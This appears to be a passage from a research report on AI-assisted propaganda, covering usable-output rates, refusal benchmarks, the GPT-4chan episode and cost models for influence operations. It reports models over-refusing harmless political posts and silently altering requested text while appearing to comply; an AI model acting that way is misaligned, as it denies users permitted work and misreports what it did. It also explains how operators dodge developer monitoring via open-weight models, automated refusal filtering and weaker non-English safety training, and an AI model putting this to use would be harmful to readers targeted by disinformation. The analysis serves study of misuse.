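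One offensive post can hurt an operator if it clashes with the persona. An operator might invent a retired nurse who worries about the safety of the local water plant. If she posts politely for months and then calls the people of the next town vermin, some readers who shared her worries will stop listening, and others may report her. If the platform suspends the account, the operator loses months of work and perhaps the connected accounts too.

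Platforms don't remove all such posts. X deleted the Grok posts that Sky News reported to it, and platforms have a reason to act under British law because the regulator can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. But CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism*, a report on TikTok, X, YouTube and Facebook's owner, Meta, describes a rapid rise in antisemitic content made with AI and gaps in the platforms' safety measures. An abusive post may stay up for a long time if nobody reports it.

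An operator can avoid most of the damage by having someone read the posts before publishing them. Slurs and threats are easy to spot, even for a tired worker reading quickly, and automatic detectors can catch many of them. Unwanted abuse therefore mostly adds the work of checking, unless the operator publishes without review.

Stereotypes are harder to catch. A message meant to win over Jewish voters could contain no rude words and still fail because it assumes that they are rich. A writer who shares that assumption may not notice it. Operators who work in a foreign language may also miss insults that any native speaker would recognise, and the Persian results suggest that they can't always rely on the chatbot to catch them.

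### When hostility is the aim

Harassment campaigns need abusive text, and campaigns to divide a community can also use it. For example, the divisive ("wedging") messages that GPT-3 wrote for CSET included racist language. Abuse also attracts less attention in places where it is common.

The clearest example is GPT-4chan, a model built by the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher in 2022. Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model, on posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racist and antisemitic remarks are common. The training data contained 134.5 million posts made over three and a half years (Mellor, 2022, *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*). Kilcher then let bots running the model post on the same board without disclosing that they were bots.

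The Next Web reported that the bots wrote about 15,000 posts in one day, more than a tenth of everything on the board. They wrote more than 30,000 in total before Kilcher stopped them. Their offensive language fitted in, but users still became suspicious, which The Gradient (2022) attributes to how often the bots posted across the board. Kilcher said people wondered why somebody from the Seychelles was in every thread, making "somewhat incoherent statements about themselves".

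GPT-4chan was a stunt, so we can't tell from it whether such posts would change anyone's mind or deepen a real dispute. 4chan was also an unusually easy place to run it. Kilcher pointed out that most websites require users to log in, which would have stopped his automated posting, and that even 4chan eventually blocked the bots. The same language would have stood out at once in a local Facebook group.

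The response to GPT-4chan also shows how little a developer or host can do once a model is public. Hugging Face, the website that hosted it, restricted access and then disabled downloads. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and some had put copies elsewhere.

### Choosing the kind of hostility

An operator who wants to divide people still has to choose how openly hostile to be. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* distinguishes overt hostility, such as an insult, from covert hostility, which includes stereotypes, code words and dog whistles (phrases that sound innocent to most people but carry a hostile meaning for some). Overt hostility suits a campaign to frighten somebody into silence, while the covert kind suits a persona that has to stay on a mainstream platform and keep moderate readers' trust.

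The researchers asked six models to write divisive social media posts, using 11 prompts from CSET's study. Some prompts were for posts urging Christians, Jews or Muslims to vote a certain way or not to vote. Others were for posts that would stir up division, for example through racism against Black people. Three paid workers rated each post. They scored hostility as 0 for none, 1 for covert and 2 for overt. The other scores ran from −1 to 1.

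| Model | Supports the intended goal | Divisive | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-LM | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| GLM | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| OPT, larger version | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| OPT, smaller version | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.24 |

Anthropic-LM, an early research model, wrote the most hostile and most divisive posts, but text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, scored more than twice as high for supporting the intended goal. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference in hostility between the two models was not. The smaller version of OPT, a Meta model, was both the least hostile and the least useful.

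Average hostility can also hide how severe the hostile posts are, which is what an operator most needs to know. A model could score 0.5 because half of its posts are covertly hostile or because a quarter are openly abusive, with the rest harmless in either case. A persona would be much more likely to lose its account in the second case.

None of the six models addressed the right audience well. The highest average score for this was 0.36, and the ratings varied widely from post to post. Hostility aimed at the wrong people doesn't help an operator, and a post that insults the group it was supposed to recruit could hurt the operator. The raters were not disinformation experts, and the sample was small, so modest differences between the models mean little.

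These models date from 2022 or earlier. Developers have since worked hard to make models follow instructions, so operators can probably now choose a post's target and tone more precisely. They may have fewer models to choose from, because commercial chatbots often refuse openly hateful requests. Someone who wants a lot of overt abuse has more reason to use an open-weight model, as Kilcher did, and to accept whatever else the fine-tuning changes.

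## How much machine-written propaganda is usable without editing?

How much machine-written propaganda is usable without editing depends mostly on which company's model the operator uses. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 current models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media. Depending on the model, 9% to 91% of replies repeated the claim at full strength or exaggerated it. Most of the other replies were refusals or watered-down posts. Older models were more likely to fail by wandering off topic or writing nonsense.

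### What counts as usable

The usable share, or *p*, is the proportion of a model's outputs that an operator could publish unchanged or after a light edit. Musser, who defines it this way, estimates that a model begins to save money when *p* reaches roughly 25%. The share depends on the operator as well as the model. A reviewer who spends longer on each post can make more of them usable, but this slows the work down.

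An operator can lose an output in four ways. The model may refuse, miss the point, write something incoherent, or make an error that gives the writer away, such as naming a committee that doesn't exist. If incoherent text counts as a glaring error, the usable share is

$$p = a \times t \times e$$

where *a* is the share of requests that the model answers, *t* is the share of answers that stay on topic, and *e* is the share of on-topic answers without glaring errors.

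Suppose an operator asks a language model for 1,000 posts against a town's new water plant, and the model answers 90% of the requests. If 90% of the resulting 900 posts stay on topic, 810 are left. If 95% of those have no glaring errors, about 770 are usable, or 77% of the posts requested.

This calculation is exact only if the 95% refers to on-topic posts alone. Researchers often measure each failure separately, and multiplying such figures assumes that off-topic posts are no more likely to contain glaring errors than the rest. They probably are more likely to, because a model that drifts off topic tends to write nonsense too. In the example, 90 of the 900 answers are off topic, and 5% of all the answers, or 45, would contain a glaring error. The number of usable posts is 810 if all 45 are off topic and 765 if none are.

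Refusals can distort the estimate much more, because they cluster by subject. A model that answers 90% of requests might refuse one in ten on every subject, or refuse everything on one subject in ten. In the second case, an operator who needs one of the refused subjects gets nothing. If a subject is obscure, such as a local rumour absent from the training data, the model may be less likely to refuse but more likely to get details like street names wrong.

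### Early results from GPT-2 and GPT-3

The first experiments used models that are now long outdated. In 2019, Kreps, McCain and Brundage tested three sizes of GPT-2 for *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). They gave each model the first sentence or two of a New York Times story about the US seizure of a North Korean ship and had it write the rest. About 500 people took part for each model size. In their own summary, Kreps and colleagues report that readers found the smallest model's stories much less credible than the original, but found those from the two larger models about as credible.

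The researchers picked the most convincing stories before showing any to readers. According to the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, they rejected stories for bad grammar or spelling, factual errors and wandering off topic. One rejected story moved from Kim Jong Un to a long passage about Easter cake. Another put a real congressman in charge of a nonexistent "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", and a third said that DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, was the initials of Kim's father. The filter can't have been very strict, because the last two errors also appear in stories by the smallest model that, according to the appendix, were shown to readers.

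A later experiment came closer to measuring unedited text. The researchers generated 300 stories with each model and ran them through a short program that removed advertising lines and unfinished final sentences but never discarded a story. For each model, about 200 people each read a different story. Readers again found the smallest model's stories clearly less credible, while their ratings for the two larger models were statistically indistinguishable. These ratings still measure credibility, which isn't quite the same as whether an operator would publish a story.

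In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain write that people could point out grammatical or factual errors in the stories and still believe them. A checker who rejects every flawed story would therefore probably discard some that readers would have believed. But a believable story doesn't necessarily persuade anyone, and in a separate experiment, the stories about immigration did not change readers' views.

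GPT-3's output needed less selection. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles from covert campaigns that probably had links to the Iranian or Russian state, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. They discarded only outputs that were too short or too long. In a December 2021 survey, they asked 8,221 American adults how far they agreed with each topic's main claim, for example that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians.

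| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, after a person improved the prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's best article of three, with the improved prompt | 52.7% |

A person who read all 18 unselected articles found that two never made the intended claim. Without those two, the gap between GPT-3 and the original propaganda could be due to chance. Musser counts the other 16 articles, or 89%, as usable. That figure is generous, because an article only had to make the intended claim to count. It is also imprecise, because a sample of 18 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 99%.

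The 52.7% figure needs more caution because the researchers used the survey answers to identify the best article on each topic, and an operator wouldn't have those answers before publishing. An operator choosing by eye would sometimes pick the wrong article and gain less. Keeping one article in three also means that only 33% of the output counts as usable, so the same model's usable share depends on how good the operator wants the articles to be.

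### What changed with the first chatbots

Chatbots followed instructions better than GPT-3 had, but some also refused requests. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023), in *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, asked each of ten models to write six news articles on each of 20 disinformation narratives, 1,200 articles in all. Team members rated the 840 articles from seven of the models. Falcon, an open-weight model, refused 35 of its 120 requests and added disclaimers to another 11 articles. ChatGPT refused three and added 12 disclaimers. The other five rated models did neither.

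OPT-IML-Max never refused a request but was still nearly useless, because it often ignored the instruction to write an article and continued the text of the request instead. Some models had no information about Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so their articles on the war were implausible until the researchers supplied a short summary of the narrative. The models also agreed more readily with regional narratives, such as a false claim that Nigerians could print their own voting cards. Vykopal and colleagues suggest that the models may have had too little information to refute these narratives.

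In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024) tested 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024. Their dataset, DisElect, contains 2,200 malicious requests for false voting information about British towns and invented claims about 50 members of Parliament. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort the replies into compliance, refusals, incoherent text and "soft refusals", in which the model writes something neutral or argues the other side without openly declining.

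Only three models (Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro) explicitly refused more than 10% of requests in any part of the test. The averages for all 13 look worse for an operator:

| Type of request | Refusals | Soft refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about members of Parliament | 12.4% | 17.5% | 29.9% |
| False voting information | 6.8% | 21.4% | 28.2% |

But the five oldest models produced 83.5% of the soft refusals and incoherent replies. Those models had little or no safety training, so many of their soft refusals were probably failed attempts at the task. An average over all 13 models greatly overstates how often the newer ones produce such replies.

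Williams and colleagues then showed 2,340 people in the UK a mix of text from the same models and text written by people, and asked them to tell the two apart. For nine of the 13 models, readers judged the text to be human-written at least half the time on average. They did so 62% of the time for Llama 3 and 59% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, both higher overall than the rate for text people had written. By early 2024, sounding human was therefore no longer a serious obstacle, at least for short pieces on national politics.

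### How often current models refuse

Refusals differ from hallucination and drift because developers train models to refuse, so making a model more capable doesn't remove them. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that the number of parameters had no effect on how often a model refused, and attributed the differences to developers' safety methods. The rate can also change between versions of a model. ChatGPT refused or added a disclaimer in 25 of 120 cases when Vykopal and colleagues tried it in March 2023, but in only 15 a few months later.

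InfoOps Bench comes closest to an up-to-date estimate of the usable share. Each week it takes new claims from media and accounts linked to the three governments, and excludes those that fact-checking found to be true or that would do little harm. Another model then judges whether each reply exaggerates, preserves, weakens or drops the claim. The judge agreed with human raters on the main result 92% of the time. The table shows eight of the 17 models as of July 2026. Its last column comes from a separate test with 50 uncontroversial facts.

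| Model | Preserved or exaggerated the claim | Weakened the claim | Wrote a post of some kind | Preserved or exaggerated a harmless fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 2.7% | 19.1% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% | 20.0% | 55.8% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 13.7% | 52.8% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 35.4% | 100.0% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.7% | 2.1% | 67.4% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8% | 11.7% | 82.7% | 98% |
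| GLM 5.2 | 75.6% | 8.7% | 86.9% | 99% |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7% | 6.9% | 99.9% | 96% |

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but in more than a third of cases it removed most of what made the claim harmful, and in another fifth it left the claim out. A count of refusals would miss these posts. They also take an operator more work to catch than an open refusal, which is obvious at a glance, because someone has to compare them with the original request. An operator who doesn't read the output may publish both refusals and softened posts.

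Some replies repeated a claim but also cast doubt on it. GPT-5.6 Luna, a related model, preserved or exaggerated the claim in 49.1% of its replies and pointed out that it was false or questionable in 61.9%. At least 11% of its replies must have done both, and a propagandist couldn't use those without editing.

By contrast, the small Ministral models from the French company Mistral exaggerated the claim in 62% to 67% of replies by adding details that weren't in the request. One reply added an accusation about turning pathogens into weapons. Such exaggeration may suit an operator who wants lurid posts, but it would be a nuisance in a campaign where many accounts have to tell the same story, because each post might contain different invented details.

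The first column of figures is therefore closer to an upper limit on the usable share than an estimate of it. Quelle and colleagues measured whether a model would repeat a claim, not whether the post was convincing or free of embarrassing mistakes. They also tested only in English and expect models to comply more often in other languages, where safety training tends to be weaker.

Refusals also depend heavily on the topic. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote no post for about 80% of the state-media requests. But in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), it refused only 13 of 540 requests for posts supporting fabricated claims. Claude Opus 5 refused three, and the other eight models refused none. The topic may not explain the whole difference, since this study counted only explicit refusals and used a different set-up.

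Small models that run on an operator's own computer may almost never refuse. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, four such models wrote 11,520 replies to online discussions in the voices of eight political personas and never refused. The same models might still refuse other tasks, because writing a sarcastic far-right comment is a milder request than falsely accusing a politician of a crime.

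Those replies often missed their target length. The models were supposed to write about 300 characters, but depending on the model, only 3% to 25% of replies to an original post came within 20% of that. For replies to a counterargument, the range was 20% to 59%. On a platform with a strict character limit, length could make more replies unusable without editing than any other problem, although trimming a post takes little time. The replies fitted their personas well, with median scores between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, but those scores came from a language model that had also written a quarter of the replies.

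### When refusals block legitimate users

A refusal can stop a teacher, journalist or campaigner as easily as a propagandist. InfoOps Bench also asked models for posts about harmless facts, such as France's hosting of the 2024 Olympics and the growth of NATO. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a straightforward post for only 70% of these facts, because it tended to add unrequested advice about journalism ethics. Part of its low score on propaganda therefore reflects caution about political posts in general. Kimi K3 and the older GPT-5.4 Mini distinguished best between the two kinds of request, with a gap of 63 percentage points between how often they wrote harmless posts and how often they wrote propaganda. The gap for the Ministral models was only 5 to 8 points, because they wrote almost anything.

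Some models also often refuse to repeat accurate criticism of a government. Quelle and colleagues tested 50 factual statements that the Chinese government would dislike, such as that Uyghur Muslims in Xinjiang have been subjected to mass detention. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests about harmless facts but only 18% of requests about these statements. Kimi K3 fell from 88% to 24%, partly because a filter run by its developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 requests before they reached the model. GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, fell only from 99% to 92%. A low score on the propaganda test can therefore come partly from censorship, which doesn't protect readers from false claims on other subjects.

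Uneven refusals can also favour one political side. In DisElect, the three models that refused most often were more likely to refuse when the persona was right-wing than when it was left-wing. They also refused more often when the target was a woman rather than a man, or a Labour politician rather than a Conservative. Models that refused malicious requests generally refused some of the 50 harmless election questions too, though Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro did not.

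*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested whether GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek models would repeat Wikipedia text on social issues. When they declined, they cited the length of the text, content policy, misinformation or legal risk. Newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly seemed to accept the request but didn't carry it out. A historian who needed the exact wording of an old racist slogan might not notice that the model had changed it.

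### What laboratory ratings miss

A post that seems fine to a researcher can seem wrong to people who live in the place it describes, and DisElect offers some evidence of this. In one of its three experiments, Londoners judged text about a false change to the date of local elections. On average, they took the models' text for human 44% of the time, compared with 53% and 48% in the two experiments about a member of Parliament. In those two experiments, text from Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro was taken for human more often than text written by people, but this didn't happen in the local elections experiment.

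Even this test was easier than a real local campaign, because models are trained on plenty of text about a city as large as London. In a small town, a post might complain about the smell from the water plant on a street that is upwind of the plant and across the river. A foreign operator checking the post would not notice the mistake, and neither would most survey raters. In the water-plant example, 95% of posts looked free of glaring errors, but the town's residents might put that share much lower.

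Rating posts one at a time also hides repetition. Participants in DisElect saw 15 items from the same model for each task, and they were less likely to think a person had written the text when a model's items resembled one another. The correlation was strongest in the London experiment, at −0.65. Repeated wording can expose a network of accounts, so the share of posts that are usable together can be lower than the share that are usable individually.

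The choice of raters also matters. The raters in the study by Vykopal and colleagues were all European men who knew about AI and disinformation, and they didn't assess how convincing or inflammatory the articles were. An operator trying to frighten parents in another country would care more about those qualities than about whether the text looked like a news article.

Laboratory tests can also make models look worse than they would in practice. Williams and colleagues told participants that they were looking for machine-written text and showed them the instructions behind each item. Someone scrolling through a local Facebook group gets no such warning. *Generative propaganda* avoids some of these problems by comparing articles that a real propaganda site published before and after it began using AI.

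## How reliable must a model be before it saves a propagandist money?

A language model starts to save a propagandist money when about a quarter of its posts are usable, according to Musser's 2023 cost model. Most current models do better than that. But the estimate covers only the cost of writing, not what an operator loses when a published mistake exposes the campaign. For an operation with a lot to lose, that risk matters more than the cost of writing.

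### What one post costs

Suppose an operator pays each writer *w* dollars an hour, and each writes *L* posts an hour. A post then costs *w*/*L* dollars. At $5 an hour and ten posts an hour, each post costs 50 cents.

With a language model, the writer becomes a reviewer, who prompts the model, reads each output and either approves it, perhaps after a light edit, or throws it away. If reviewing is *a* times as fast as writing, the reviewer gets through *aL* outputs an hour. Each output costs *w*/(*aL*) in wages plus *c* in computing. Only a share *p* of the outputs are usable, so the operator pays for 1/*p* outputs to get one post:

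$$\text{cost per post} = \frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{w}{aL} + c\right)$$

If reviewing is five times as fast as writing, the reviewer handles 50 outputs an hour, and each costs 10 cents in wages. If computing adds one cent per output, the total is 11 cents. When three in four outputs are usable, a finished post costs 11 cents divided by 0.75, or about 15 cents.

The model saves money when this cost is below *w*/*L*. Multiplying both sides by *pL*/*w* gives

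$$p > \frac{1}{a} + \frac{cL}{w}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.20 + 0.02, so the operator breaks even when 22% of outputs are usable. Because computing adds so little, it is nearly as accurate to say that the model saves money when *a* times *p* is more than 1. Goldstein and colleagues use this simpler rule. In their example, a fifth of outputs are usable and reading is five times as fast as writing, so the product is exactly 1 and the operator breaks even.

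| Usable share | Outputs reviewed per usable post | Cost per post | Saving compared with a human writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | $1.10 | −$0.60 |
| 22% | 4.5 | $0.50 | $0.00 |
| 25% | 4 | $0.44 | $0.06 |
| 50% | 2 | $0.22 | $0.28 |
| 75% | 1.3 | $0.15 | $0.35 |
| 100% | 1 | $0.11 | $0.39 |

Most of the saving comes from making an unreliable model moderately reliable. Raising the share of usable posts from 25% to 50% saves 22 cents a post, while raising it from 75% to 100% saves less than four cents. An operator whose model already produces usable posts three times out of four would therefore gain very little from one that never failed, at least in writing costs.

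### Musser's estimates

Nobody outside these operations knows the true values, so Musser gave each input a wide range.

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | Job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms, 2014 to 2022 |
| Posts written per hour | 5 to 25 | Reported quotas at the same organisations |
| Speed of reviewing compared with writing | 2 to 10 times | Studies of programmers using AI assistants |
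| Computing cost per output | $0.0006 to $0.024 | Developers' 2023 prices for a post of about 40 tokens, with an allowance for operators who run their own model |

The lower end of the wage range comes from a job offer that a group called Cyber Front Z made in 2022 to a reporter for the St Petersburg outlet *Fontanka*. The group expected 200 comments a shift. Across the ranges, a human post costs between 6 cents and $1.91, and 44 cents on average.

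Musser then drew 10,000 random combinations of inputs and calculated the costs for each. On average, the model broke even when 25% of its outputs were usable, and 95% of the results lay between 12% and 51%. Nearly all of that spread came from uncertainty about how much faster reviewing is than writing. When 75% of outputs were usable, the operator's writing costs fell by about two-thirds. Over ten million posts, the saving averaged $3 million, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

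Some states have published more than ten million posts. From the data that Twitter released about accounts it had removed between October 2018 and December 2021, Musser estimates about 17 million tweets each for Serbia and Saudi Arabia and five million for Russia. Some of these operations were already heavily automated. Many of the Saudi and Egyptian accounts' posts were automatic quotations from the Quran, which a language model can't make cheaper.

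The same calculations suggest that propagandists have little reason to build their own model. Musser compares a perfect model that costs $4.6 million to train with an open-weight model that costs $600 to fine-tune and produces usable outputs 85% of the time. The perfect model becomes cheaper only after about 410 million posts.

### What monitoring adds to the bill

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close the accounts responsible. Musser assumes that regaining access takes a worker between half an hour and two hours each time. At $5 an hour, the midpoint of that range costs the propagandist $6.25. If 75% of outputs are usable, the model in the example stays cheaper than human writers until the company detects about 4% of outputs, or one in 24. Musser's average for this threshold is also 4%.

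That result assumes that the operator's only alternative is to write by hand. Suppose the operator could also use a slightly worse open-weight model that no company monitors. If 70% of its outputs are usable, each post costs 15.7 cents, compared with 14.7 for the commercial model. The operator will now switch if the company detects more than about one output in 800. Switching adds only a cent to each post, or roughly $100,000 over ten million posts, so monitoring can push this operator off the commercial model but can't make the campaign much more expensive.

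Musser's summary of results gives a much higher figure, $740,000, for the same two shares of usable output. That figure doesn't follow from the paper's formula, which yields about $100,000 at the average values of the inputs. Elsewhere the paper puts the added cost at under $250,000 when the open-weight model performs 90% as well as the commercial one, which does fit the formula.

Operators don't always choose the cheapest option. CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, a plain-language summary of the work, predicts that some small campaigns will use a commercial model even when they know the developer is watching, because setting up their own model takes money and effort. A closed account or a refusal may be enough to make those operators give up.

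### How well do the numbers hold up?

The wages and quotas come from a handful of reports, almost all about Russia and some more than ten years old. These figures hardly affect the break-even point, because an operator pays writers and reviewers the same wage, but they do affect the size of the saving. An operator who pays $1.41 an hour for 25 comments can save at most about six cents a post.

The estimate of reviewing speed is weaker. Musser took it from programming, where, in one Google study, coders accepted about a quarter of an assistant's suggestions and became 6% more productive. That makes *a* times 0.25 about 1.06, so reviewing was a little over four times as fast as writing. Reviewing propaganda may be quite different. In the worked example, a reviewer has 72 seconds to prompt the model and check each output, which is generous for a 30-word comment. But if checking a news article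 takes half as long as writing it, *a* is 2 and the model has to be usable 52% of the time to save money.

The formula also includes the same reviewing time for every output, though a simple program can discard most refusals before anyone reads them. This matters for the most cautious models. In the test by Quelle and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a post in only 19% of replies and kept the claim at full strength in 9% of all replies. At 9% usable, the formula gives a cost of $1.22 per usable post. If the reviewer reads only the posts, the cost drops to about 32 cents, which is less than the 50 cents a human writer costs. A high refusal rate is therefore a smaller financial obstacle than it looks, although repeated refusals may draw the developer's attention.

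Computing has become much cheaper since 2023. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, notes that OpenAI charged $120 per million tokens of GPT-4's output in early 2023, and later about a fifteenth of that for the comparable GPT-4.1. At the lower price, a 40-token post costs about three-hundredths of a cent. The saving makes almost no difference when a human reviews the posts, since the break-even share in the example only falls from 22% to 20%.

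The low price of computing matters far more if the operator does without the reviewer. Ten million posts would then cost around $3,200 to generate at the lower price, against $5 million for human writers at 50 cents each. Models that reason before they answer produce more text than the operator publishes, so the bill could be several times higher, but it would still be trivial. Puri simulated disinformation campaigns on the scale of past ones, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and found that consumer-grade hardware could usually handle the work, but cautions that nobody has fully shown that models of this size write well enough.

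A second model could do some of the reviewing instead of a person. If that works, even a very unreliable model could save the operator money. Suppose the review costs one cent per output, on top of the cent for writing. The operator then breaks even when only 4% of outputs are usable, and a model that fails nine times out of ten still produces usable posts for 20 cents each.

Using a second model to screen posts probably works for some failures and not others. InfoOps Bench relies on a model to judge whether a post still makes its intended claim, so a model can filter out most refusals and watered-down posts. But a second model is likely to miss a local mistake, such as a complaint about the water plant's smell on the wrong street, because it has no more information about the town than the first.

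### The rest of the budget

Musser's formula also compares the model with human writers, but some kinds of content were already available for less. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought fake engagement from commercial suppliers to test how well social media platforms resist it. In one part of the experiment, €121 bought 17,442 comments on their advertisements. That is less than one euro cent per comment, including the use of the fake accounts. A model with a human reviewer costs far more, at 15 cents a post. For bulk comments that nobody reads closely, these prices support The Next Web's claim that propagandists had cheaper options than a language model.

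Basic accounts are cheap too. Most platforms verify new accounts by sending a code to a phone number, and a large market supplies the numbers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives an average price per verification of $0.10 for the UK, $0.26 for the US and $4.93 for Japan, where SIM cards cost more and the rules require photo ID. Prices rose 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp before national elections, but did not rise on Facebook or Instagram.

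A network of 1,000 accounts that each post ten times a day for five weeks would produce 350,000 posts. Writing them by hand would cost $175,000, compared with about $51,000 using the model in the example. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues identified fake accounts and found that platforms removed half of them within five weeks. At that rate, the network would lose 500 accounts, and verifying their replacements at the British price would cost $50.

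Musser's remark that accounts can cost more than content may still hold, because a newly verified account isn't worth much. It has no followers or history, and people have no reason to believe it. An operator has to pay for staff time or advertising to change that. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, accounts ready to run advertisements cost far more than ordinary ones, especially on YouTube.

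The best public evidence about a large operation's budget comes from a criminal case against the alleged accountant of Project Lakhta, the Russian effort that included the Internet Research Agency. The US Department of Justice's *Russian National Charged with Interfering in U.S. Political System* puts the project's proposed budget at more than $35 million between January 2016 and June 2018, only part of it for the United States. The listed expenses include activists, social media advertisements, domain names and proxy servers, which hide where internet traffic comes from. Musser's $3 million saving would be less than a tenth of that budget. The comparison is rough because nobody has published a count of everything Lakhta posted, but it suggests that cheaper writing would have cut only a small part of the operation's costs.

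Cheaper posts also don't guarantee more influence. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated social network to study whole campaigns, which it divides into ten phases from reconnaissance to evaluation. In the simulation, a post can change a user's opinion only after the user has seen it, so an operator who halves the cost of writing but reaches the same people saves money without gaining influence.

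*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, Two Six Technologies' analysis of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, found that they weren't using AI to post more and were probably using it to improve quality. This suggests that price wasn't what limited how much they posted. The finding is compatible with Musser's result, since an operator could publish the same number of posts with fewer staff, but the formula leaves out the benefit of better writing. A model that writes fluent, varied English helps the operator avoid the odd idioms and copied phrases that used to expose networks, and this may be worth more than 35 cents a post.

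Some organisations may ignore the savings. Musser points out that a government department whose status depends on the size of its staff has little reason to replace staff with language models, unlike a private firm that sells influence by contract.

### The price of getting caught

The formula counts an unusable output as wasted reviewing time. It has no term for a bad post that gets past the reviewer, and such a post can cost the operator an account, a network or the whole operation. Let *s* be the share of published posts that contain a slip leading to exposure, and *K* the loss each time. The cost of a post becomes

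$$\frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{w}{aL} + c\right) + sK$$

The model in the example saves 35 cents a post when 75% of its outputs are usable. The saving disappears when *sK* reaches 35 cents. The losses in this table are made up for illustration, except the ten-cent loss, which is the price of verifying a new account in Britain.

| Loss from one exposed slip | Rate of slips that cancels the saving |
|---|---|
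| $0.10 (a throwaway account) | None: the model still saves money if every post costs an account |
| $100 (a persona with some history) | About 1 post in 280 |
| $10,000 (a network of linked accounts) | About 1 post in 28,000 |
| $1 million (a large operation) | About 1 post in 2.8 million |

One post in 28,000 is a demanding standard, but most errors don't expose the operator. For that to happen, a reader has to notice the mistake, suspect more than carelessness and link the account to the operator's other accounts. With a glaring error in one published post in 1,000, the operator with $10,000 at stake would lose the saving only if more than one in 28 of those errors led to exposure.

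The calculation also assumes that human writers never make mistakes, which is too generous. The relevant figure is how many more damaging mistakes the model makes than the people it replaces. If it makes fewer, the lower risk of exposure is another reason to use it. No published study has measured that difference well enough to put a number in the formula.

The formula needs a further correction for long campaigns, because an investigator can expose a network only once. It counts the full loss for every slip, which is correct if the operator rebuilds the network each time but overstates the total loss if the first exposure ends the campaign.

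An operator who fears exposure can pay for more careful review. In the example, halving the reviewer's speed raises the cost of a post from 15 cents to 28, still well below the 50 cents that a human-written post costs. The extra 13 cents is worth paying if it prevents at least one $10,000 slip in every 75,000 posts. So the risk of exposure usually justifies keeping a human reviewer, but much less often justifies giving up the model.

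### Which operations can tolerate errors

Campaigns that flood a topic with noise can tolerate nearly any error because their accounts are cheap to replace. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* describes several known operations, including the pro-Chinese network Spamouflage, as putting quantity and mass targeting ahead of quality. For such campaigns, it hardly matters how much of a model's output is usable or whether a person reviews it. Their main constraint is that few people pay attention to them.

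Harassment and one-to-one persuasion can also work despite many factual errors. The main risk for the propagandist is a message that reveals a machine wrote it, such as a refusal in the middle of an argument.

An operator has more to lose with a persona that has spent a year in a local Facebook group, such as a retired nurse who worries about the water plant. One strange mistake may lose the operator a hundred dollars' worth of work, so the operator can afford one in at most one post in a few hundred. A good model can achieve that error rate with a reviewer who knows the town, but perhaps not alone.

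Errors do the most damage to operations that depend on other people's trust. An operator who wants respectable outlets to republish a front site's articles has to get them past editors. A state that wants to hide its role may also face sanctions or a diplomatic dispute if an error leads investigators to it. These operations publish relatively few texts, so cheaper writing saves them little, while a single mistake can undo years of work. They can still use a model for first drafts, but they have good reason to pay someone to check every line.

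## What went wrong in real operations that used AI?

The usual problem in the operations that investigators have exposed was a lack of readers, not mistakes by the model. Model failures did matter in at least one case, in 2023, when a network of fake accounts revealed itself by accidentally posting a chatbot's refusals. The few operations that reached more people got their stories into news outlets, and one of them also employed people who didn't know whom they were working for.

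### How the Breakout Scale works

Investigators can rarely measure how many minds an operation changed, partly because they don't know what its operators wanted. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) gives an example from May 2016, when Russia's Internet Research Agency covertly organised two opposing rallies in Houston over an Islamic cultural centre. Fewer than a dozen people protested against the centre, about 60 turned out to oppose them, and nobody was hurt. Nobody outside the agency knows whether it wanted violence, so investigators can't judge whether the rallies succeeded.

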